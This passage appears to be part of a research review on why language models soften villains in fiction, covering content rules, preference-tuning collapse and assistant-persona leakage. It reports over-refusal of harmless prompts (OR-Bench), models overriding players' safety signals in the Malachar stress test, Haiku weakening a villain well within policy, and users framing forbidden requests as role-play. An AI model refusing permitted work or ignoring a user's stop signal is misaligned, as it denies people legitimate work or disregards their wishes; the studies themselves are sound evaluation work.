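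Safe completions could improve some villains. A model that judges requests might refuse any scene with a poisoning, while one that judges its own replies can write the scene without giving the dose. OpenAI tested the method mainly on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and not on fiction, so its effect on villains is uncertain. Refusals could become rarer while diluted scenes become more common, and a developer who tracked only refusals would see an improvement.

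### Safety traded against role-play

*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a conflict between safety and role-play quality in nine chat models, from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, all older than the models in Moral RolePlay. It measured safety with multiple-choice questions on offensiveness, bias and five other topics, and role-play quality with SocialBench, which covers a character's knowledge and style, memory for the conversation, and social behaviour.

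They report a trade-off in every model, but their calculation guarantees one. They took each model's normalised average scores for safety (S) and role-play (U) and converted them into shares:

P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U) and P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

The shares always add up to one, so when one rises the other falls. A model that did well on both tests would get the same even split as a model that did badly on both.

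Tang and colleagues also report that, of all their measures, safety conflicts most with how well a model reproduces villains' negative social behaviour. Their statistic is the variance, across models, of the difference between the two scores. That variance can be large because the scores move in opposite directions or because one of them varies a lot from model to model, so it doesn't establish a conflict either.

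Their training experiment is better evidence. They identified 21 villains among the 95 characters in RoleBench, a role-play dataset, and trained LLaMA-3-8B (2024) on data containing between 0 and 50 percent villain dialogue. As that share rose, the model's scores on the bias and offensiveness questions fell steadily, while its scores for role knowledge, style and villainous social behaviour went up.

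In this experiment, training a model to play villains made it less safe. The rules account depends on the reverse effect, that training a model to be safe makes it worse at playing villains. The first effect makes the second more plausible, but it could occur without the second. The experiment also didn't involve any content rule. It showed that training on characters' lines changed how the model answered general questions, and that kind of spillover between a character and the assistant fits the entanglement account at least as well as the rules account.

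The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose is more relevant to softening, because it weakens villains on purpose. They compute a number G, between 0 and 1, for how closely a user's message resembles typical exchanges with the villain in question. They call this *risk coupling*. A question about bombs has high coupling with the Joker, and a question about the weather presumably doesn't. They then draw a weight for safety, w_s, from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 − G and whose mean is

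μ = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · sigmoid(k(G − 0.5))

where w_min and w_max are the lowest and highest mean weights and k sets how sharply the mean climbs between them. Higher coupling gives safety a higher average weight with less randomness. The weight on role-play is what remains, w_u = 1 − w_s.

These weights set the targets for a new round of villain dialogue. The safety target is always the maximum. The role-play target is

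R_min + 2w_u(R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest role-play scores. With a role-play weight of 0.5, the target is the maximum. With a weight of 0.1, it is only a fifth of the way up from the minimum. So the more a question concerns the villain's own villainy, the weaker the portrayal the method aims for. Tang and colleagues generate 20 replies for each prompt, keep those that a safety model scores above a threshold, and train on them.

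They report better safety with very little loss of role-play quality. That is encouraging for developers who want safe villains, but a test of knowledge, style and memory could easily miss that Agnes has stopped being cunning if she still knows all the facts of her story. There is no evidence that commercial developers use this method. But a developer who ran villains' dialogue through an ordinary safety filter before training on it would select the milder lines in much the same way, perhaps unintentionally.

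### A villain told to stay in character

Ghate and colleagues tested a villain whose instructions leave little doubt about what the user wants. Lord Malachar the Undying is a lich-king, an undead sorcerer, in a fantasy game. His system prompt requires the model to stay menacing and never acknowledge that this is a game. It also bans graphic violence and hatred that mirrors real-world bigotry. If the player gives a real safety signal, such as the safeword "lantern" or a statement that they are under 18, the model must ease off immediately, staying lightly in character if possible.

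Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), Qwen3-32B (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) each played Malachar in 240 conversations of up to eight turns. GPT-5-mini (2025) simulated the players and graded the replies. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst turn, so the percentages below give the share of conversations with at least one such failure.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
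| Clearly broke character | 73.0 | 4.0 | 19.7 |
| Clearly abandoned menace | 27.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Lost menace at least partly | 73.0 | 17.0 | 39.9 |
| Clearly overrode a safety signal | 3.8 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
| Clearly too graphic or hateful | 0.5 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

Haiku's most conspicuous failure was breaking character, but the figures on menace are more informative about softening. A partial loss of menace means remorse, a much softer tone, or threats too hedged to frighten. Subtracting clear failures from the total leaves 46 percent of Haiku's conversations in which the worst lapse in menace was partial, compared with about 32 percent of Gemma's and 17 percent of Qwen's. These figures are the closest these studies come to a direct count of softened villains, but they include conversations that also failed in other ways. At least 19 percent of Haiku's conversations must have contained both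 a partial loss of menace and a clear break in character.

Ordinary players would probably see these failures less often, because Ghate and colleagues built the system to find them. It writes scenarios that put pressure on a particular principle and spends a growing share of each run, from 45 to 60 percent, on variations of scenarios that have already caused trouble. Of 42 variations on scenarios in which Haiku had clearly failed as Malachar, 86 percent produced the same failure again. Haiku's weakness is therefore reproducible, but because the search adapts to each model, the percentages partly reflect which scenarios it tested.

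Ghate and colleagues hypothesise that a model fails where its role conflicts with a default it learned in training, which for Haiku would be putting safety first. They didn't vary the training to test this. They cite Yi and colleagues in support, so their explanation isn't independent of the one Moral RolePlay left unproven.

A rule against dark fiction is also a poor explanation for many of Haiku's breaks in character. The breaks cluster where players step outside the story or try to control the game. An honesty rule may apply there, because Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Other breaks may come from following the safety instruction. A model that pauses a frightening scene for a child is likely to mention that the scene is a game, which the grader counts as breaking character. Ghate and colleagues don't report how many of the breaks followed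 a safety signal.

The lost menace is harder to explain by the published rules. The prompt had already excluded gore and bigotry, leaving a theatrical, contemptuous villain well within policy, and Haiku still weakened him. Qwen and Gemma maintained the menace far better, but they also continued it after players had asked them to stop. Some of their apparent fidelity may come from failing to detect when a player had stopped speaking in character.

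### Rules that spread beyond their wording

The main difficulty for the content-rules explanation is that models already portray egoists less faithfully than more moral characters, though selfishness and vanity break no published rule. Defenders can reply that a model may learn a broader lesson from a rule than the developer intended, so a ban on usable crime instructions could also affect how it plays characters who commit no crime.

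Models do over-apply rules. *OR-Bench*, a benchmark presented in 2025, tested chat models on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Models that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. Many examples in the Model Spec guard against this error. OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse to calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" for someone who shows no sign of wanting to build one, or to refuse to translate a question about whether cannabis is legal. OpenAI probably included these examples because models have made such mistakes.

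In the 2026 role-play evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely sided with its assigned role in *RoleCDE* and also weakened a rule-abiding Malachar. Neither result is a refusal, so over-application may also affect how a model plays a part it has accepted.

But these results don't fully support the argument, because over-refusal tests mostly use harmless requests that share words or subject matter with harmful ones, such as a geometry problem about a bomb. A vain man boring his dinner guests doesn't resemble anything in the policies, so a model would have to learn a very broad lesson to connect him with them.

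If models had over-generalised a rule about crime, they should also be worst at playing murderers and better at playing merely vain characters, whose behaviour is further from what the rule forbids. Yet models play malicious characters only slightly worse than egoists. The over-generalisation account could still hold if the learned rule is broad enough to cover all bad conduct equally, or if raters mark down unpleasant characters without being told to, though that bias would not come from a content rule.

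A lesson that broad would also have turned the rule into a trait, as the entanglement account describes. Deleting the rule from the policy would then change nothing until the developer retrained the model, and perhaps not even then if other training data taught the same trait.

### Whether permission helps

If a rule weakens a villain, lifting the rule should strengthen him. The levels in the Model Spec make this prediction more precise for OpenAI's models. Explicit permission from the user should produce a more insulting villain, because users can lift the rule against abuse. It shouldn't produce usable instructions for making poison, because no user can lift the rule against those. Permission shouldn't make Agnes any more deceitful either, because the policy never forbade her to deceive Edmund.

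The published role-play studies don't test this. Yi and colleagues told every model that it was an expert actor, but they had no comparison group. Ghate and colleagues told every model to stay in character, and Haiku often broke character anyway, but they didn't measure how Haiku behaves without that instruction. Jun and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with and without an instruction to stay in character, and the instruction barely helped.

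That result counts against the idea that the model misunderstood the task. It is weaker evidence about content rules, because telling a model to act well is different from telling it that dark fiction is allowed. Users who want forbidden content often present their requests as role-play, so safety training may make a model less likely to comply with requests framed that way. A developer's permission should carry more weight than a user's, since OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. A fair test would have to state the permission plainly in the developer's instructions.

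OpenAI instructs its models to translate, paraphrase or proofread text that users supply, even if it contains sensitive material the models wouldn't normally write, as long as they add nothing forbidden. This rule could help separate the explanations. If a novelist has drafted a merciless Agnes and asks only for grammar corrections, the model should leave her character unchanged. If it softens her, for example by making her hands shake, it has gone against OpenAI's published policy.

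## Probability concentrated on common continuations

On the collapse account, preference tuning could weaken Agnes even if no rater objected to her, because a preference for familiar writing is enough. The mathematics shows how even a slight preference of this kind can narrow a model's output a great deal, but it also makes it hard to see why villains should be weakened more than heroes.

### From a rater's taste to a narrower model

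Let x be the prompt, y a possible reply and r(x, y) the reward for that reply. Preference tuning looks for a model π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over replies drawn from the new model, π. It grows as π drifts from the reference, and the constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift.

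Putting both terms under one average gives

average of [r − β log(π / π_ref)] = −β · average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]

Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by Z, its sum over all possible replies, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is

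π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Zhang and colleagues add an assumption about raters. They split the reward into the true quality of a reply and a bonus for familiarity, which they measure by the probability that a base model gives the text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

The weight α is the strength of the raters' bias. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

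The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so among them π* is proportional to π_ref^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution.

Suppose Agnes has four equally good next moves. She shouts a threat with probability 0.50, has a change of heart with probability 0.30, quietly persuades Edmund to drink with probability 0.15, and spills the cup by accident with probability 0.05. At γ = 3, cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.804, 0.174, 0.022 and 0.0008. The quiet persuasion drops from about one scene in seven to one in 46. Even a small rater bias α can do this, because only its ratio to β matters. If β is 0.1, an α of 0.2 gives γ = 3.

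A low β narrows a model's output even if raters don't care about familiarity. If one scene earns 0.5 more reward than another and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first scene over the second by e⁵, or about 148. Narrow output therefore doesn't by itself show that raters prefer familiar text.

The derivation also treats the reference model and the base model as the same. Developers usually start preference tuning from a supervised fine-tuned model, whose output distribution differs from the base model's. The raters' bias then pulls the fine-tuned model towards text to which the base model assigns high probability, and the result is no longer an exact power of either distribution.

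### Whether raters favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical reply, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B (2024) as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

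The same study found a weaker version of the pattern in four other preference datasets, where the preferred reply was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons don't control for quality, and the preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 instead of people.

So the bias probably exists, though some of it may be a reasonable preference for clear prose, since two equally correct replies can differ in clarity. Its strength in fiction is much less certain. Correctness is an odd way to match two stories, and the estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 300-token scene with β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives γ = 6.7, but dividing α by 300 first gives about 1.02.

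An exponent of 1.02 can still matter because the probabilities of long texts differ by enormous factors. If one scene's log-probability is higher than another's by an average of 0.1 per token, the bias raises its odds by a factor of about 1.8. This favours the more familiar scene, but much less strongly than in the worked example.

### Where the variety goes

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, asking a model for five responses with their probabilities, is evidence that preference tuning leaves much of the model's range in place. They call this verbalized sampling and tested it on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from ordinary requests.

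One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three printed examples from ordinary requests, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Human raters saw a smaller improvement in stories than in jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the rating for pairs of stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06, and for pairs of jokes from 1.83 to 3.01. Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once, since a plain list without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 92.8 percent of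 the possibilities, and also asking for probabilities lowered this to 87.2 percent. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities helped slightly.

Writers can therefore ask for several versions of Agnes at once, though even then none of them may be cunning. Zhang and colleagues report that their method doesn't make models less safe, so it seems to widen a model's range without removing its safeguards against harmful answers. A learned tendency to avoid writing successful poisoners might survive in the same way.

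They also measured diversity in poems at successive stages of Tulu 3 (2024), a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference tuning. About 70 percent of the loss came before preference tuning, so bias among raters choosing between replies can't explain that part. Some of the drop may come from a change in prompting, since a base model doesn't take instructions.

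However, supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by *collision probability*, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match. For Agnes, this is the sum of the squared probabilities of her four moves, which rises from 0.365 to 0.677 after sharpening. Its inverse, the effective number of choices, falls from 2.7 to 1.5.

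Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on survey answers and computer programs written by people. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models repeated survey answers too often, with collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of people. On the programming tasks, some models were too varied, with a collision rate as low as 0.74 times the human one. Training on more examples moved the models closer to human diversity, whether they had started out too repetitive or too varied.

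They also prove that the gap between a model's collision probability and the target's can't exceed the square root of the divergence between the two distributions. A model that has learned its target well enough must therefore be about as diverse as the target. Fine-tuning a model on enough scenes with cunning poisoners should produce varied and cunning poisoners.

Their results don't contradict the argument about preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward the distribution of the examples, so more data brings it closer. Preference tuning moves it toward π*, and if raters favour familiar text, π* is too narrow however much data the developer collects. Skobelev and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They also cite research in which the stage that lost the most diversity differed between model families, so Tulu's pattern isn't universal.

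If tuning sharpens a distribution, rare options should become rarer without disappearing. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found something like this in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model used "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, and the most frequent 1 percent of content words made up between 46 and 62 percent of word occurrences, compared with 25 percent in a set of human poems. Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words. The comparison with human poems is rough because that set held only 1,442 poems, and the study included no base models. Still, sharpening would produce this kind of preference for stock words with a long tail of rare ones.

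### Sharpening and tilt

Raters may also dislike a scene because it is dark. Suppose they lower the reward of every malicious continuation by δ. Tuning then multiplies the odds of a malicious continuation against a harmless one by exp(−δ/β), however common the malicious one was before tuning. With δ = 1.6β, that factor is about one fifth. The table applies this factor to Agnes's four moves, counting the threat and the persuasion as malicious, and gives the figures as percentages.

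| Agnes's next move | Before tuning | Sharpening, γ = 3 | Tilt, factor 1/5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouts a threat | 50 | 80.4 | 20.8 | 47.3 |
| Has a change of heart | 30 | 17.4 | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| Persuades him to drink | 15 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Spills the cup | 5 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.2 |

The tilt makes Agnes kinder but no more likely to shout instead of scheming. It reduces the odds of threats and persuasion by the same fraction, so threats remain 3.3 times as likely as persuasion. Sharpening raises that ratio to 37. Tuning can produce a Maeve who rages when she should be charming only if it sharpens a distribution in which rage is already more common, or penalises deceit more than aggression, as Yi and colleagues suggest.

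With both effects, Agnes shouts or repents 98 percent of the time, which is how the softened Agnes behaved. The probabilities are invented, but they show that a modest moral penalty and a preference for common continuations can together nearly eliminate a character that either alone would only make rarer.

The two effects differ most clearly in what they do to good characters. Suppose a nurse is trying to save Edmund, and her four possible moves are all kind, with the same starting probabilities as before. The tilt doesn't change those probabilities, because it penalizes none of her moves. Sharpening still raises her most predictable move to 80 percent and almost eliminates her least predictable one. It would therefore be evidence of tilt if tuning made a model worse only at writing villains, and evidence of sharpening if it made all characters more predictable.

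### Flattened stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, traced how a model's stories change during post-training. They compared four versions of OLMo 32B: the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each version continued human stories from four cut-off points, between 40 and 90 percent of the way through, and the researchers compared these continuations with the real endings. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written in workshops for the collection *Tell Me A Story*, and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing site.

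To measure how evenly a story moves between topics, the researchers converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio is higher when a story dwells on one topic and then jumps to another than when it moves in equal steps. For the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio was 8.0 percent below the human level in the base model, 15.1 percent below after supervised fine-tuning, and 22.2 percent below after DPO and the final stage. More than a third of the flattening was present before any post-training.

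They also trained a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each category for the *New Yorker* stories.

| | Human | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
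| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Conflict collapsed after the base stage, but the prompt changed at the same step. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were told to act as a fiction writer and continue the story to its conclusion in the same style. Li and colleagues attribute the change at this step to the new prompt and the training together. The collapse would otherwise look like strong evidence of tilt, since sharpening wouldn't be expected to shrink the most common emotion.

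The base model also wrote strangely long sentences. Its continuations of the *New Yorker* stories averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 in the human endings. The researchers sampled all the models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely and may have hurt the base model's output most. Its 46.7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much anger the model had learned to put into a story.

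The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO is a cleaner comparison, because the prompt stayed the same. Surprise and curiosity fell by almost half and conflict by about a fifth, while fear and sadness rose slightly. If raters had mainly penalised dark material, fear and sadness would probably have fallen too. The model's five continuations of each opening also became more alike. Their variation was 83 percent of the base model's after fine-tuning, and 37 to 43 percent after DPO and the final stage. The change at the DPO step looks more like sharpening than a general penalty on dark material.

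Style also converged. Before post-training, the model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the style of the human endings, but by the end of post-training it varied only about half as much. The human stories from *The New Yorker* differed clearly in style from those in the other two collections, which resembled each other, but the final model's continuations were almost indistinguishable in style across all three.

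Three other model families, compared only before and after post-training, changed in the same direction but by less. After post-training, conflict and surprise together made up 33 to 39 percent of sentences on the *New Yorker* stories, not far below the human 41 percent. The final OLMo model's share was only 21 percent, so OLMo's stories may be unusually flat.

The emotion counts are a poor measure of cunning, however. A model could match the human share of every emotion without writing any characters who lie successfully. When the faithful Agnes admits that Edmund was right about the cook, a classifier would probably label the sentence neutral or warm, while the softened Agnes, who shouts, would add to the conflict score.

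### Elias in the lighthouse

Stock characters offer a way to trace narrow output back to training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, which included the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the professions keeper and clockmaker. Just over half of the stories had a lighthouse.

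These words aren't common in human fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels and 4 times in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. So tuning didn't simply increase the frequency of names that were already the most common in human fiction.

The words were more frequent in OLMo 3's post-training data, though still rare. Of its 78,958 stories, 3,053 contained at least one of them. The share rose from 3.0 percent in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 percent in preference tuning and 10.9 percent in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can disproportionately influence what a model writes.

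This suggests but does not show that raters preferred lighthouses. Most of the stories with these words were in the supervised data. In the preference data, each accepted story is paired with a rejected one, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted stories. If the rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the preference data did not train the model to favour the name.

Sharpening could still explain how such a rare pattern took over, because it favours the single most likely text rather than the most likely kind of text. Lighthouse stories could come to dominate because their wording is slightly more repetitive than that of other stories. Suppose one story has a probability of 3 percent and 97 others have 1 percent each, all equally good. At γ = 3 the first story rises to 22 percent, and at γ = 5 to 71 percent.

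The same effect is the best answer to the objection that fiction is full of charming poisoners. Suppose there are 60 possible scenes in which Agnes is charming, each with a probability of 1 percent, and four stock scenes in which she repents, each with a probability of 10 percent. At γ = 3, the total probability of a charming scene falls from 60 percent to about 1.5 percent. It is plausible that charming scenes vary more, because a scene in which Agnes charms Edmund depends on details such as the cook, the spoons and the honey, while any repentant poisoner can have a trembling hand. But the studies described here don't measure whether faithful villains are more varied than softened ones.

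A model forbidden to use one stock choice may simply use another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried several ways of making character names less repetitive in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When they banned the most common names, the models began repeating other names, many of them invented. They got better results by asking for several sets of names with probabilities and penalising names that had appeared before, which cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. A writer who tells a model that Agnes must not repent may likewise get another stock scene instead of a cunning one.

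Hamilton and Mimno also suggest a possible moral cause. OLMo's post-training stories include much fan fiction and adult material, but the finished model seldom writes either. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving stories about lighthouse keepers as the safe choice. That would be a tilt, but they leave the question to future work.

Their breakdown by dataset gives this idea little support. Data derived from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, has the highest share of stories with the stock words, at 22.8 percent, but that is only 23 stories. A much larger dataset for teaching models to follow instructions has almost as high a share, at 20.4 percent.

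### Happy endings

A preference for happy endings would be clearer evidence of tilt. The idea that models have one goes back at least to *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which compared film synopses from Wikipedia with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same settings and genres. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6 percent of the human synopses but 1.3 percent of GPT-4's. Stories that fall, recover and then fall again made up 9.3 percent of the human synopses and 1.7 percent of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also gave more than half of its stories the most common human plot, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again.

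GPT-4's preference for the most common plot fits sharpening, but its treatment of decline is harder to explain that way. Steady improvement accounted for 4.4 percent of the human synopses, and steady decline was about three times as common. In GPT-4's synopses, steady improvement accounted for 13.0 percent and was ten times as common as decline. Sharpening never makes the less likely of two texts the more likely one, but it can do this to two kinds of story if the rarer kind is more repetitive, as it did with the charming and repentant versions of Agnes. So if GPT-4's starting distribution resembled the films, its stories of improvement may have been much more alike than its stories of decline, or something else may have pushed it towards good outcomes. Tian and colleagues suggested training on human feedback as one possible cause. GPT-4 is now an old model, and recent films may differ from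 the stories it learned from, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reports a similar cheerfulness in 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini (2024), a smaller OpenAI model. The model wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries, and nearly all had the same plot: someone lives in or returns to a small town, reconnects with its traditions, and solves a minor problem by organising a community event. The stories softened real conflicts or left them out.

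Romance was almost absent too. A penalty on malice wouldn't explain that, and sharpening the distribution of human fiction probably wouldn't either, since love stories are so common. Rettberg and Wigers didn't ask for villains, so their study concerns what the model writes when the prompt leaves the plot open. A prompt that describes a remorseless poisoner leaves much less room for a story about a village festival.

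### Why sharpening would spare heroes

The main difficulty for the collapse account is that models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones. The exponent γ is the same for Valjean as for Agnes, so sharpening should make both more predictable.

A defender of the account can point out that a predictable performance can still be faithful. A fidelity score covers one performance at a time, so a model that writes nearly the same Valjean every time can still score well if that Valjean is in character. Sharpening lowers fidelity only where the most likely performance is out of character. Perhaps the obvious action is usually in character for a paragon, while a schemer has to do something less obvious.

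But the probabilities in π_ref depend on the prompt, and the prompt describes the character. If the model before tuning already tends to follow a description of Agnes as warm, patient and without remorse, sharpening should make her more reliably cunning. Sharpening alone can soften her only if that model already favours a softened Agnes, or if it divides probability among so many faithful versions that a stock version is more likely than any one of them.

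Results from OLMo make it hard to believe that this is the whole explanation. Li and colleagues found that DPO made the model's continuations much more alike. Jun and colleagues found that, in the same model family, DPO roughly halved fidelity in immoral scenes and slightly raised it in moral ones. The rise fits the idea that DPO sharpened a character the model already played correctly. But before DPO, the model played immoral scenes almost as faithfully as moral ones, so sharpening should have had a similar effect on both.

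A bias in the raters' preferences explains the difference more easily. If raters marked down the nastier of two otherwise similar replies, DPO would have trained the model to avoid nastiness, and moral scenes would have had little of it to remove. Jun and colleagues didn't check the preference pairs for such a bias, so this explanation is inferred from the result and doesn't establish what the raters disliked.

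Sharpening is better at explaining the form that softening takes. When something makes a successful poisoning less likely, the model still has to write a scene, and a sharpened model will tend to produce the most familiar alternative. That could be why even a character as different as Maeve ends up in a shouting match, and why a repentant Agnes is likely to have a shaking hand.

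## The assistant persona carried into the characters it voices

According to the entanglement account, the assistant persona makes a faithful Agnes less likely. How much influence its traits have depends on what happens to the persona when a user asks for another character.

### Two pictures of role-play

One view is that a model voicing a character swaps one simulated speaker for another. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous janus, treats a language model as a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues hold a similar view. If Agnes simply replaces the assistant, the assistant should influence her no more than Jean Valjean influences the model's portrayal of Joffrey.

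In the other picture, the assistant plays Agnes as an actor would and remains present beneath her. Some training aims at something close to this. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as post-training that puts traits, values and manner into a model's weights, to create "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". If a developer fully succeeds, that persona will also be present when the model voices Agnes as she hands Edmund the cup.

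In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, which holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant is roughly a character in a story that the model generates, the model should be able to replace it with another. But Marks and colleagues also consider persona leakage possible, in which case parts of the assistant would remain in the new character. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model* that it is confident the proposal describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that the description is complete.

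A softened scene fits either picture, so researchers have compared a model's activations when it speaks as the assistant and as someone else.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues (2025) began with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and demon, and wrote five system prompts for each with help from Claude Sonnet 4. They combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. The model also gave 1,200 answers as its ordinary self.

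A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers, at a layer halfway through the model. This turned each role into one long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on.

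In Gemma 2 27B (2024), Qwen 3 32B (2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024), between 4 and 19 directions were enough to account for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles in each direction, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end of the first, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

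The Assistant Axis, the difference between the default assistant and the average role, points in a similar direction to the first component. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between them was above 0.71 in every model, where 1 means the same direction.

The axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how wicked the role is. Lu and colleagues found the angel and the demon about equally far away. In Qwen, a different component separated caregivers, counsellors and healers from hackers, spies and saboteurs, with the assistant somewhere between the two groups. A model could therefore move far from its assistant persona without getting any closer to Agnes.

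The traits associated with the axis fit some softened villains better than others. In Qwen, "transparent" was towards the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" were towards the other. Transparency leaking into Maeve could explain why she gives away the location of the key, but not why she snarls. The traits most similar to Llama's default assistant included "patient" and "diplomatic", and Gemma's included "calm", so leakage from these assistants should have made Maeve more polite.

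### Whether post-training created the axis

Lu and colleagues tested how much of this structure existed before post-training by giving the base version of Gemma the finished model's answers and repeating the analysis. The first three components were nearly the same, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that a base model represents the difference between a consultant and a bard when it reads their words. It is weaker evidence of how the base model would write those characters, because the finished model wrote the text.

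They also steered two base models along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant's end made the models speak more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The models also used words such as "friendly" and "kind" more often when describing themselves. Much of the assistant's character seems to come from helpful people in the pretraining text.

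This history makes entanglement possible but doesn't show that it occurs. A base model can distinguish a therapist from a poisoner and still write both faithfully. The entanglement account is right only if post-training made the therapist's traits harder to switch off when the model writes the poisoner. The comparison of base and finished models didn't measure whether it did.

### Pushing a character towards the assistant

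Steering the finished models gives more direct evidence that the axis affects role-play. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because the models usually accepted these roles while still calling themselves AIs. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Before steering, Qwen in the role of an economist named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

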